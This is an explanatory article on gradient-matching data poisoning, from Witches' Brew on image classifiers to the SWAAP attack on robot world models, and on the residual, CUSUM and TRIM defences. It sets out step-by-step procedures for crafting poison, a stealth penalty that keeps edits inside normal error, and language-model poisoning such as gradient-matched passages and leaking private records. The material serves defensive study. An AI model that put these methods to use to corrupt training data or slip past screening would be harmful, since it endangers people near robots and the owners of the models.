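# Gradient-matching poisoning attacks and the defences against them: residual tests, CUSUM change detection and TRIM-style trimmed training

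## What can a poisoner change, and where can a defender step in?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes or adds training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not directly alter the model or the training code, and the victim trains the model as usual. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known attack of this kind dates from 2006 and corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

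In gradient matching, a later way of computing poisoned data, the attacker chooses data whose training updates point in a direction fixed in advance. Earlier work used it against image classifiers. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, used it to attack models that predict the next state of a simulated robot. They report that their attack, SWAAP, got past three standard defences: a test for implausible data points, a running-sum alarm called CUSUM, and a training method called TRIM that leaves out the worst-fitting examples.

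### Training, targets and residuals

In supervised training every example pairs an input x with a target y, the output that the example tells the model to predict. The model is a function f with adjustable parameters w, often millions of them. A loss measures how badly the predictions fit the targets. Where the targets are numbers, the usual loss is the mean squared error:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)²

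At each training step, the program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves w slightly the opposite way to reduce the loss. Each example contributes a term to this gradient. For a model with a single output, and leaving aside the factor 1/n, that term is 2(f(x, w) − y)∇f(x, w). It is zero when the model predicts the example perfectly and grows in proportion to the prediction error.

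That error is the residual, the difference between a recorded target and a model's prediction of it, or the size of that difference. A defender can compute residuals for new data under a reference model, which is a model the defender trusts, such as one trained earlier on clean data. Even a good reference model leaves residuals on clean data because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so a careful poisoner keeps the residuals of poisoned data within that normal range.

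### A robot, its log and a small edit

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A planner can run candidate sequences of actions through it, compare the predicted outcomes and carry out the most promising sequence, so bad predictions can lead to bad actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If its internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path, the planner may choose it, and the robot may have no time to stop. This can happen without an attacker. Planning also tends to amplify errors, because they build up over imagined steps and the search favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

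Suppose a company pretrains a world model for warehouse robots on a large general dataset, then periodically fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the logs each robot records on its own floor. Each log entry is a transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. For example, when a robot brakes, the log might record that it stopped 40 centimetres further on. An attacker with access to the log changes only the distance, from 40 to 37. After enough such edits, the fine-tuned model predicts shorter braking distances than the floor allows, and a planner that relies on it brakes too late.

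The robot is invented, but the pipeline is the one Hu and colleagues assume. They say an attacker could get in through a compromised logging path, a data-aggregation service or an insider with write access. The attacker can overwrite the recorded next state in a limited share of transitions but cannot change the state, action or reward. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers an attack through the outside firms that supply recordings of human-operated robots. The attacker alters video frames in ways that still look safe, and the harm appears only when a world model generates synthetic training data from them.

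The braking distance example also shows why numerical targets are harder to police than labels. With ten classes, an attacker who relabels a picture of a cat has only nine wrong labels to choose from, and anyone looking at the picture can see the mistake. (Subtler attacks on classifiers keep the correct label and alter the image.) A braking distance, however, can take any value between 40 and 37 centimetres. A value of 39.5 is only slightly wrong, and a dusty floor could have produced it.

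If an attacker shifts a target by δ, that example's contribution to the gradient changes by exactly −2δ∇f(x, w). The attacker can therefore adjust the effect smoothly, or spread it over many examples by shifting each one slightly. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue that spreading often works better, because where many identical sensors share one vulnerability, compromising more of them takes little extra effort, and smaller changes are harder to notice. Attackers have more options with world models. In the main SWAAP experiments, the next state is a list of 512 numbers, so the attacker chooses the direction of each shift as well as its size.

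### How much, to what end, knowing what?

The poisoned fraction is the share of the training examples that the attacker has changed, but papers calculate it differently. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide the injected points by all points, clean and injected. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, divide by the clean points alone, so adding 100 points to 900 clean ones gives 10% by the first method and 11% by the second. SWAAP replaces transitions instead of adding them. In its main experiments it may change 500 of the 5,000 fine-tuning transitions, or 10%, but the model was pretrained on a million clean transitions. As a share of all the training data, the changed transitions make up about 0.05%. The 10% figure matters to a defender who screens the fine-tuning data, while the 0.05% better reflects the effort an attacker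 needs to get in.

Attackers also differ in their aims. An indiscriminate, or availability, attack lowers the model's overall performance, while a targeted attack changes its output on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance metrics. Targeted attacks are much harder to detect. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that these attacks leave no footprint at the level of the whole distribution. SWAAP is indiscriminate, since it tries to lower the agent's overall return (the total reward it collects), but its designers accepted less damage in exchange for stealth.

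Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

Most of the SWAAP results assume a white-box attacker, who has the architecture, the pretrained parameters and the fine-tuning loss. Hu and colleagues present this as a worst case and also report a preliminary gray-box test. The white-box assumption is strong but not unreasonable. Rathbun and colleagues point out that training a leading world model takes enormous computing power (they cite one that took 4,096 high-end Nvidia chips), so robot developers are likely to build on public models, which an attacker can also download.

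Poisoning in general has happened outside the laboratory. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to mistrain Gmail's spam filter; and a flood of near-identical ransomware samples sent to the scanning service VirusTotal. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026) describes a campaign that offers website owners links to buggy code for AI companies' crawlers to collect.

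None of these accounts describes gradient matching, and no documented case of real attackers using it has turned up. The evidence on it comes from experiments, which in SWAAP's case used simulated tasks. Real attackers may not need anything so elaborate. Researchers who examined images that had caused problems for a commercial phishing detector found cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimised attacks. Still, the three incidents on NIST's list all hit systems that kept learning from new data after release, and the warehouse robot has the same weakness.

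### Before, during and after training

A defender can step in at three points.

Before training, the defender can screen the data. In the general method Koh and colleagues describe, the defender fits an anomaly detector, scores every example, discards those beyond a threshold and trains on the rest. A residual test is one such screen, which flags data whose residual under a reference model is too large. CUSUM is another, which adds up small deviations along a sequence until the sum crosses a threshold. Screening depends on poisoned examples differing from clean ones in some way that affects the score. The data used to fit the detector also matters. Koh and colleagues' defender fits it to the mixed data, poison included, whereas the residual test in the SWAAP study relies on a model pretrained on clean transitions, which gives the defender a considerable advantage.

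During training, the defender can change the procedure to reduce the influence of bad examples on the model, without having to identify them with certainty. TRIM does this by repeatedly fitting the model to the examples with the smallest residuals and leaving out the rest. Other methods train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote.

After training, the defender can inspect the finished model or compare its predictions with what happens. For the warehouse robot, that means comparing predicted braking distances with real ones. Hu and colleagues observe that this is a late stage to catch a problem, because the robot may do harm before anyone has collected enough evidence to diagnose the model.

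Ordinary security comes before the statistical defences, because a defender relies on them less if nobody can tamper with the log unnoticed. NIST recommends using access controls and records of where data came from alongside them.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives each of nine data files a suspicion score. The five clean files score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the four poisoned files score 4, 6, 8 and 9. The defender flags every file that scores above 5.5. This catches three of the four poisoned files, a true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) of 0.75. It also flags one of the five clean files, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.2. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but lowers the TPR to 0.5.

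AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned file above a random clean one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Here the poisoned file scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Poison is usually rare, so even a modest FPR can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Among 5,000 transitions of which 500 are poisoned, a detector with the rates above (0.75 and 0.2) would flag 375 poisoned transitions and 900 clean ones. A detector with a respectable AUC can also perform poorly at any threshold a defender could accept. In one simulated pushing task, with SWAAP's stealth setting turned far down, the CUSUM detector reached an AUC of 0.864, but at its working threshold it caught 40% of the poisoned trajectories, with an FPR of 6%.

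### Fixed rules and attackers who know them

A non-adaptive defence applies a fixed rule that nobody has adjusted to the attack it faces. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence in use. A fixed rule is a weaker obstacle than its record against older attacks suggests, because those attacks didn't try to make the poison look normal. Computing poisoned data is an optimisation problem, so an attacker who knows the rule can add it as a constraint and do as much damage as possible while staying under the threshold.

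Koh and colleagues showed that attacks designed to evade a defence can succeed against linear classifiers where existing attacks fail. Their set of data filters stopped every existing attack they tried. They then designed attacks to get past the filters, either by placing poisoned points close together so that each had near neighbours and looked normal, or by including the filters as constraints in the optimisation. With the filters running, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. They warned that defences tested only on basic attacks can give "a false sense of security". These were linear models sorting text into two classes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to world models, but the same reasoning should apply.

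*Pick Your Poison* (2026) argues that many defences are still tested only against unoptimised attacks, such as randomly selected poison, which can drastically understate how vulnerable a system is. *SoK* (2025) reviewed how researchers evaluate defences against backdoors (poisoning that makes a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears). It found that the fraction of poisoned data was chosen arbitrarily and was usually low, which makes the defence look more effective. Many studies also don't report how well the attack works without a defence, so readers can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

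Knowing the defence does not guarantee that an attack will succeed, however. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a filter for text-summarisation data that looks for examples with unusual influence on the model. When the attacker spread the poison evenly across the range of influence, the filter still caught 73.8% of the poisoned examples, down from 90.4%. A separate check on the finished models flagged all the poisoned ones, but their average score of 8.1 was close to the threshold of 7.5. The defence's own designers ran this attack, and an outside attacker might have pushed harder. Attackers also do not always need detailed knowledge of the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave their attacker no information about it, only a general preference for inconspicuous data, and the attack still got past the existing defences they tried.

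SWAAP falls between these cases. Its objective includes a term that keeps the changes to the targets about as large as the clean model's prediction errors, and the residual test that screens the data uses the same clean model as its reference. The attack is therefore close to adaptive against that test. Hu and colleagues did not test a defender who responds to the attack, and they say they have not ruled out that stronger detectors could catch it.

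## How does gradient matching turn an attacker's goal into poisoned data?

An attacker who wants to compute poisoned data faces two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The victim solves the inner one by training, which picks the parameters w that minimise the training loss. The attacker's problem is the outer one: to pick changes δ to the data so that the parameters the victim ends up with do harm. Write L(w, δ) for the training loss on the altered data, and A(w) for the attacker's loss, a number that is low when the model misbehaves in the way the attacker wants. For the warehouse robot, A could be low when the model predicts braking distances that are too short. The attacker then wants to

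minimise A(w\*(δ)) over the allowed changes δ, where w\*(δ) minimises L(w, δ) over w.

The obvious way to reduce A is to calculate how it responds to each change in the data, then adjust the data accordingly. By the chain rule, that response is ∇A(w\*) multiplied by dw\*/dδ. The first factor is easy to compute. The second is how much the trained model would change if one pixel, or one braking distance, were slightly different. To compute it, the attacker has to differentiate through the whole training run, because a change in the data alters the first training step, which alters the parameters from which the second step starts, and so on through thousands of steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, point out that doing this naively would take terabytes of storage even for a toy task such as reading handwritten digits, because it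 requires keeping the intermediate results of every operation.

MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, reduced the computation by differentiating through only two training steps at a time, but had to do this for 24 models at different stages of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) puts the total at nearly 8,900 passes through the training data.

The direct route has since become feasible, at least for small classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues save a few checkpoints and rerun stretches of training between them, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The derivatives of ordinary training were still often infinite or useless, because small changes to the data could change the outcome abruptly, so they had to modify the network to make the outcome vary more smoothly. They then altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) in CIFAR-10, a standard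 set of small pictures in ten classes, and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The same images cut the accuracy of an unmodified network from 92.8% to 82.6%. Gradient matching is a substitute for this calculation that takes less computation but produces a somewhat weaker attack.

### Copying a gradient

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call one particular photograph of an otter a Labrador. The crude method is to put the photograph into the training set with the label "Labrador" and let ordinary training do the rest, but anyone checking the data would see the mistake. An example affects training only through the gradient it contributes, however, so other images that contribute the same gradient would do just as well. Geiping and colleagues therefore look for small changes δᵢ to P correctly labelled training images such that

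∇A(w) ≈ (1/P) Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w),

where ℓ is the loss on a single example and A is the loss on the otter labelled "Labrador". If this held for every w that the victim passes through, each step that reduced the loss on the poisoned images would also reduce the attacker's loss.

No set of images can satisfy it throughout, because gradients vary enormously in size over the course of training. So the attack asks only for the right direction. It minimises

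B(δ) = 1 − cos(∇A(w), Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The attacker evaluates B at a single fixed w, taken from a network already trained on clean data.

The direction of the poison gradient matters more than its length because the victim's learning rate rescales every step. A poison gradient of half the ideal length still lowers the attacker's loss, only more slowly, and the victim passes over the data many times. A gradient at right angles to the ideal doesn't lower the loss, whatever its length. When Geiping and colleagues replaced the cosine with the squared distance between the gradients, which also penalises differences in length, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%. The squared distance did work better on very narrow networks.

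The procedure runs as follows:

1. Download or train a clean network, freeze its parameters and compute ∇A for the otter.
2. Pick P training images that really do show Labradors and add small random changes to their pixels, none larger than a bound ε.
3. Shift, crop or flip each image at random, as the victim's training program would, and compute B.
4. Work out how B depends on each pixel, adjust the pixels to lower it, and cut back any change that exceeds ε.
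5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds.
6. Do all this from eight random starting points and keep the set of images with the lowest B.

The fourth step takes the derivative of a gradient, which takes little computation compared with differentiating through a training run. This step involves only the poisoned images, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the calculation took less than four hours of GPU time. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days.

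The attack depends on the random cropping in the third step because most victims crop and flip their training images. Poison computed without the cropping succeeded every time against a victim who trained on unaltered images, but only 32.5% of the time against one who cropped and flipped them. Including the cropping raised the second rate to 91%.

### What the descent argument proves

Why should matching a gradient at one set of parameters steer a whole training run? *Witches' Brew* offers a proposition. Suppose the victim takes plain gradient steps, from w to w − η∇L(w). For a small step, the attacker's loss changes by about −η∇A·∇L, so it falls when the angle γ between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. If the step is too long, curvature can cancel the gain. Let K be a bound on how fast ∇A can change from place to place. Then the attacker's loss is sure to fall if

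ηK < cos γ · ‖∇A‖ / ‖∇L‖.

(The printed proposition inverts the ratio of the two gradient lengths; the version here follows its proof.) Under the second half of the proposition, if the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, ∇A shrinks to zero, so the victim unwittingly drives the attacker's loss to a stationary point.

This guarantee assumes alignment, which the algorithm only works towards at one value of w. The algorithm also aligns only the gradient of the poisoned images, whereas ∇L averages over the whole training set, typically at least 99% of it clean. Geiping and colleagues measured the average alignment during training and found that it stayed positive throughout in a network trained on poisoned data, but turned negative after the first phase in one trained on clean data. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the alignment would have to be measured again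 for a different kind of model.

The attacker's loss can also be high at a stationary point, so the model might still classify the otter as an otter. The second half of the proposition is false as stated. Training slows as its own gradient shrinks, and it can stop at a minimum of the training loss where the gradient of the attacker's loss is not zero. This happens in the regression example below, even though the two gradients are perfectly aligned. The proposition is best read as explaining why a single well-aligned step helps the attacker, but whether the steps add up to a successful attack has to be tested by experiment.

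### The image results of 2020

Geiping and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the victim's newly trained network put the chosen image in the class the attacker wanted. A bound of 16 means no colour value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Data and victim | Poisoned fraction | Bound ε | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 16 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, ResNet-18 | 1% | 8 | 45% |
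| CIFAR-10 benchmark, VGG11 (poison computed on ResNet-18) | 1% | 8 | 8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |
| ImageNet, Google Cloud AutoML | 0.1% | 32 | 1 run in 5 |

ResNet-18 and VGG11 are image classifiers of different designs, and AutoML is a commercial service that trained a model on uploaded data without revealing how. In the first of these settings, MetaPoison had a success rate of 42.5%, and the older Poison Frogs about 1%. Gradient matching was the first attack to work on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet set. Its 80% success rate on ImageNet represents eight successes in ten cases, with one training run each.

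The benchmark rows show how much the attacker gains from knowing the victim's architecture. An attacker who doesn't know it can make up part of the difference by computing the poison on a mixture of networks. When the mixture included VGG11, success against VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%.

Accuracy on all other images changed by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a victim who checked the usual metrics would not have noticed the attack. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time when it targeted one image, but only 36% of the time per image when it targeted four, because the targets had to share the poisoned data. With 4% poisoned and sixteen targets, the success rate fell to 18% per image. Making a model less accurate overall requires a different attacker's loss, one that can be reduced by moving the parameters in a single direction.

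### When the target is a number

The attack on images doesn't change the labels, so it has to alter pixels. An attacker who can edit numerical targets has a much easier calculation. Shifting a target moves the gradient along ∇f(x, w) in exact proportion to the size of the shift, so the attacker can find the shifts needed at any given w by solving a set of linear equations instead of running hundreds of rounds of search.

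Linear regression is easier still. The model is f(x, w) = w·x, so ∇f is just x, whatever the parameters are. Shifts that push the gradient the right way at one w push it by exactly the same amount at every other w, and the problem of alignment wearing off during training disappears. So does the nested optimisation, because the trained model has a formula. If X is the table of inputs and y the list of targets, least squares gives

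ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and shifting the targets by δ adds (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀδ. To move the parameters by a chosen amount Δw, the attacker solves Xᵀδ = XᵀXΔw. That is one equation for each parameter, with one unknown for each target the attacker can edit. If there are more editable targets than parameters, there will usually be many solutions, and the attacker can pick the least conspicuous.

Here is the smallest useful case. A dataset has 100 points. Each input x is either +1 or −1, and each target is y = x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the true slope is 1. The victim fits a line through the origin, which gives a slope of

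ŵ = Σxy / Σx² = Σxy / 100.

The attacker edits ten targets, adding 1 where x is +1 and subtracting 1 where x is −1. Each edit adds 1 to Σxy, so together they raise the slope by 10/100 = 0.1. If the attacker instead added 1 to all ten targets, five at x = +1 and five at x = −1, the edits would be just as large but their effects on the slope would cancel.

Each shift here equals one standard deviation of the noise. The slope changes by 0.1, which is also the standard error of a slope fitted to 100 clean points (1/√100), so a victim who looked only at the slope could attribute the change to chance. In general, the slope changes by the poisoned fraction times the size of the shift. Shifting ten points by 1, twenty by 0.5 or one by 10 therefore has the same effect on the model, though the three look very different to someone inspecting the data.

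Suppose the attacker actually wants a slope of 2, so the attacker's loss is A(w) = (w − 2)². The clean fit is exactly 1, and the victim continues training from there on the poisoned data in small steps. Until the slope reaches 1.1, raising w lowers both the training loss and the attacker's loss, so the cosine between their gradients is 1 at every step. Training stops at 1.1, where the poisoned training loss has its minimum. The attacker's loss has dropped from 1 to 0.81 and would keep falling if w rose further. Although the gradients were perfectly aligned, the slope has moved only a tenth of the way to 2, because the distance depends on how many targets the attacker edits and by how much.

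Neural networks trained on numerical targets fall between this case and the image classifiers. The gradient is still linear in the targets at any fixed w, but ∇f now changes as w moves, so shifts computed for the starting parameters gradually become less accurate. This should be less of a problem when training is a short round of fine-tuning from a model the attacker already has, as in SWAAP's main setting.

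### How much poison is enough?

For some models there is a floor below which no poisoned data will work, however clever. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who decides in advance on the exact parameters w of a goal model and adds poisoned points so that training ends there. Training can rest at w only if the gradient there is zero. With ε poisoned points for every clean one, the attacker needs

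g_clean(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0,

where each g is an average gradient. The poison has to cancel the pull of the clean data.

In least-squares regression a poisoned point contributes (w·x − y)x, and since y can be any number, this can be as large as the attacker likes. Any positive fraction of poison is enough. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, is different. Suppose the goal model gets most of the clean points wrong, so that training on them pulls away from it. To hold it in place the attacker adds points that the goal model gets right. But the logistic loss flattens out once a model classifies a point correctly and with confidence, so such points exert little pull. Measured along w, the pull of one point never exceeds about 0.28. That gives a threshold of

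τ = max(w·g_clean(w) / 0.28, 0),

and if ε is smaller than τ, no poisoned dataset can produce that goal model.

On a toy dataset with two inputs, Lu and colleagues could reduce a classifier's accuracy from 100% to zero once the ratio of poisoned to clean points passed the threshold. For the larger classifiers they tried, the thresholds ranged from about 1 to 2.5, so reaching the goal model exactly would take at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. These thresholds are rough because they were calculated with the two-class formula on problems with ten or more classes, where the strictly valid bound is several times lower. For neural networks, passing the threshold is also necessary but may not be sufficient.

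An attacker who will accept any bad model can do damage with poison well below the threshold. With 3% poison, Lu and colleagues' attack, gradient canceling, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 percentage points. Gradient matching, adapted to the same purpose, lowered it by 6.0 points. They attribute part of its weakness to matching only direction and not being directed at a particular end point. But their poisoned images could contain colour values that no real image has. When Engstrom and colleagues ruled those out, gradient canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point at 2.5% poison.

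The result for regression similarly assumes that the attacker can set a target to any value. In the example with 100 points, editing ten targets can move the slope from 1 to 2, but each target has to shift by 10, or ten standard deviations of the noise. If the attacker keeps every shift to 1 or less, those ten edits can move the slope by at most 0.1. In regression, then, the mathematics of training sets no minimum on the amount of poison. The attacker is limited by how large an edit can go unnoticed, so the quality of the defender's checks matters a great deal.

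### Matching gradients with text

Unlike numerical targets, words can't be changed by small amounts. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, got round this by optimising the probabilities of the possible words at each position, which are continuous, and then sampling a passage from the result. Their purpose was benign, to help a data owner prove that someone has trained a language model on her text. She picks a secret prompt and a secret response, neither of which appears in the data, and plants passages whose gradient matches that of the secret pair. In models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch, the planted passages had to make up less than 0.005% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest model then gave the secret responses so reliably that the probability of this happening by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

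The passages were gibberish, however, and an off-the-shelf quality filter rejected every one. This trade-off is much worse than the one a regression attacker faces, because text doesn't allow small edits. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient matching to attack language models, making them memorise and leak private records that the attacker has never seen.

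A related attack, Infusion, picks and alters training examples by estimating each one's influence on the finished model. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), it changes behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on language models fade as training continues. Gradient matching also relies on a calculation made at one point in training, so longer training might weaken its effects too, though *Winter Soldier* shows that they can survive a full training run from scratch.

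### How often does it work?

The attack's success rate varies widely with the image and the target class. Xu and colleagues took 100 test images of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and used gradient matching to try to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the data and did eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack worked every time in 59% of the 900 combinations of image and class, and less than 40% of the time in 17% of them.

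Whether an attack on a given image will succeed is partly predictable without running it. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly during training. For aeroplanes, attacks on the 50 most consistently classified images succeeded 47% of the time, against 94% for the 50 least consistent. Some of the least consistent images need little attacking because clean models often misclassify them anyway. Extra poison did not make up the difference. In a comparison of ten images from each end of the scale, attacks on the stable images succeeded 64% of the time with 1% poison and 73% with 5%, while attacks on the unstable images succeeded 70% of the time with only 0.1%.

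The measure is better at picking out extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 images drawn at random from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, the pattern partly reversed, and the least consistently classified images were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models that had not learned the classes well enough for their training history to be informative.

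Scoring success as all or nothing probably exaggerates the variation, since an image pushed nearly to the boundary counts as a failure. Regression has no such boundary, and in the example with 100 points, the ten edits raise the fitted slope by exactly 0.1 whatever the noise.

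## How does the attack work on a model that predicts the next state?

In the otter example, the attacker's loss was easy to write down. It is harder to write down for a world model, because the harm comes from the planner's choices, and many prediction errors don't change those choices. A large error about a corner of the floor that the warehouse robot never visits has no effect, but a 3-centimetre error in its predicted braking distance next to a shelf could cause a crash.

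Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can perform much worse even when its model's predictions stay accurate. They took a model of cartpole, a standard task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and altered only its last layer, about 1% of the parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the agent's reward, with a heavy penalty for any loss of accuracy on validation data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the fit to the validation data slightly improved. A defender choosing between the two models on fit alone would have picked the altered one. But Lambert and colleagues edited the parameters directly, and Wang and colleagues point out that the result is no evidence that an attacker who can only change data could do as much.

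SWAAP tries to attack a next-state model through its fine-tuning data. Stage 1 searches for a goal model that makes planning fail while staying close to the true dynamics. Stage 2 computes poisoned transitions that pull ordinary fine-tuning towards that goal model.

### Stage 1: a model that misleads the planner

Most of the experiments attack TD-MPC2, an agent that encodes each observation as a list of 512 numbers and predicts how the list will change. Before each action, its planner tries out 512 candidate three-step action sequences in the model and refines them over six rounds. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The planner uses a learned value estimate to account for what happens after the third step.

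Write w for the world model's parameters, J for the return in the real environment and D for the model's squared prediction error. The attacker wants to

minimise J(the policy that looks best under w) + λD(w),

where λ sets how much accuracy matters. This is another nested problem, since the model affects the return only through the policy it leads to. Hu and colleagues avoid differentiating through the policy's response by adjusting a policy and a model together. Each round goes roughly as follows:

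1. Copy the current policy and train the copy for 30 steps inside the current model. The copy approximates what the victim would learn to do.
2. Adjust the original policy so that it earns less in the real environment and more in the imagined one.
3. Adjust the model so that the original policy looks better in imagination and the copy looks worse, with a pull back towards the true dynamics.

If the search works, the attacker has a policy that fails in reality and a model under which that policy looks best. For the warehouse robot, the policy would brake late and the model would predict that late braking is fine.

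The adjustment to the model requires knowing how the imagined return responds to its parameters. Hu and colleagues call this response the transition gradient:

∇J_model(w) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)) ∇log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; w) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, V(sₜ₊₁) is the return expected from the next state onwards, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P is the probability the model assigns to the next state. The formula weights each imagined next state by the return that follows from it, so a step along the gradient makes high-return outcomes more likely.

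Suppose the model gives a probability p that the robot stops short of a shelf, for a reward of 10, and 1 − p that it hits the shelf, for a reward of 0. The imagined return is 10p, which rises by 10 for each unit of p. The formula gives the same result, since the successful stop contributes p × 10 × (1/p) = 10 and the crash contributes 0. To make late braking look good, an attacker raises p for late braking.

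TD-MPC2 predicts a single next state instead of a distribution, so the experiments use a version of the attack that shifts the predicted state in whichever direction changes the value estimate.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) had already published essentially the same formula in *RAMBO-RL*, under the name "model gradient". They explain that an ordinary policy gradient changes how likely the agent is to take each action, while this one changes how likely the model makes each outcome. SWAAP uses the formula to attack the agent, but *RAMBO-RL* used it to protect agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It trained the model to be pessimistic where the recordings were sparse, which produced policies that stayed cautious there.

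Stage 1 took one to two hours on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card. It also requires a clean copy of the environment so that the attacker can measure real returns. Hu and colleagues tested the current model in the real environment every ten rounds, and afterwards they could choose a saved version with both a low return and a small deviation from the truth.

### Stage 2: writing the goal model into the log

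SWAAP chooses next states whose combined gradient points towards the goal model, although an attacker who has that model could simply copy its predictions into the log.

The attacker first collects 50,000 clean transitions and computes g_goal, the gradient that would move the pretrained model's predictions towards the goal model's. The attacker then ranks the 5,000 fine-tuning transitions by their residual under the goal model and selects the top 10% to alter. These records fit the goal model worst, so training on them unaltered would move the victim model away from it.

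The attacker then adjusts the next states in those 500 records to minimise

(1 − α)(1 − cos(g_data, g_goal)) + α Σ (‖s̃ᵢ − sᵢ‖ − ‖f(xᵢ, w₀) − sᵢ‖)²,

where g_data is the gradient of the whole fine-tuning set, sᵢ is a recorded next state, s̃ᵢ is its poisoned version and f(xᵢ, w₀) is the pretrained model's prediction from the state and action xᵢ. The cosine term is the one from *Witches' Brew*. In the sum, ‖s̃ᵢ − sᵢ‖ is the length of the attacker's shift and ‖f(xᵢ, w₀) − sᵢ‖ is the clean model's own error on that transition. The penalty is zero when the two are equal, and it grows if the shift is either longer or shorter.

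If the clean model is off by 2 centimetres when it predicts a braking distance, the attacker moves that record by about 2 centimetres. The penalty doesn't restrict the direction of the shift, so with 512 numbers the attacker can still choose from an enormous range of shifts of that length.

The stealth weight α sets the balance between the cosine term and the penalty. The cosine term can never exceed 2, while the penalty adds up over 500 transitions, so an α of 0.9 does not mean that the attack is "90% stealthy".

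SWAAP aligns the gradient of the entire fine-tuning set, whereas *Witches' Brew* aligned only the gradient of the poisoned images, so the 500 poisoned transitions have to make up for whatever the 4,500 clean ones contribute. The attacker therefore has to read the whole log as well as write to part of it.

### Keeping a trajectory consistent

A log that stores whole trajectories contains most states twice, once as the outcome of one step and once as the starting point of the next. If the attacker changes only the outcome, the robot appears to stop at 37 centimetres and then set off from 40. A defender could catch this without a model by checking that each step starts where the previous one ended.

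Hu and colleagues therefore tried a variant that writes the poisoned state in both places. They added a second term to the matching step to make the poisoned state also lead plausibly to the next recorded state under the next action. With 5% of transitions selected, the return on humanoid-walk, a task in which a simulated human figure learns to walk, fell from 868 to 784. The main attack, with 10% selected, reduced it to 775. They describe the variant as weaker, which is expected because it has less freedom to choose the shifts, but the two runs used different poisoned fractions and their results are within each other's spread.

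The variant also requires more access, because the attacker must edit the starting state of the following record too.

### Results on twelve tasks

In the main experiments, the agent fine-tuned its pretrained TD-MPC2 model on 5,000 transitions, and the attacker could alter a tenth of them. Hu and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings so that fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data did no harm. They ran ten seeds (independent repetitions) per task and averaged each over 10 or 50 episodes, depending on episode length.

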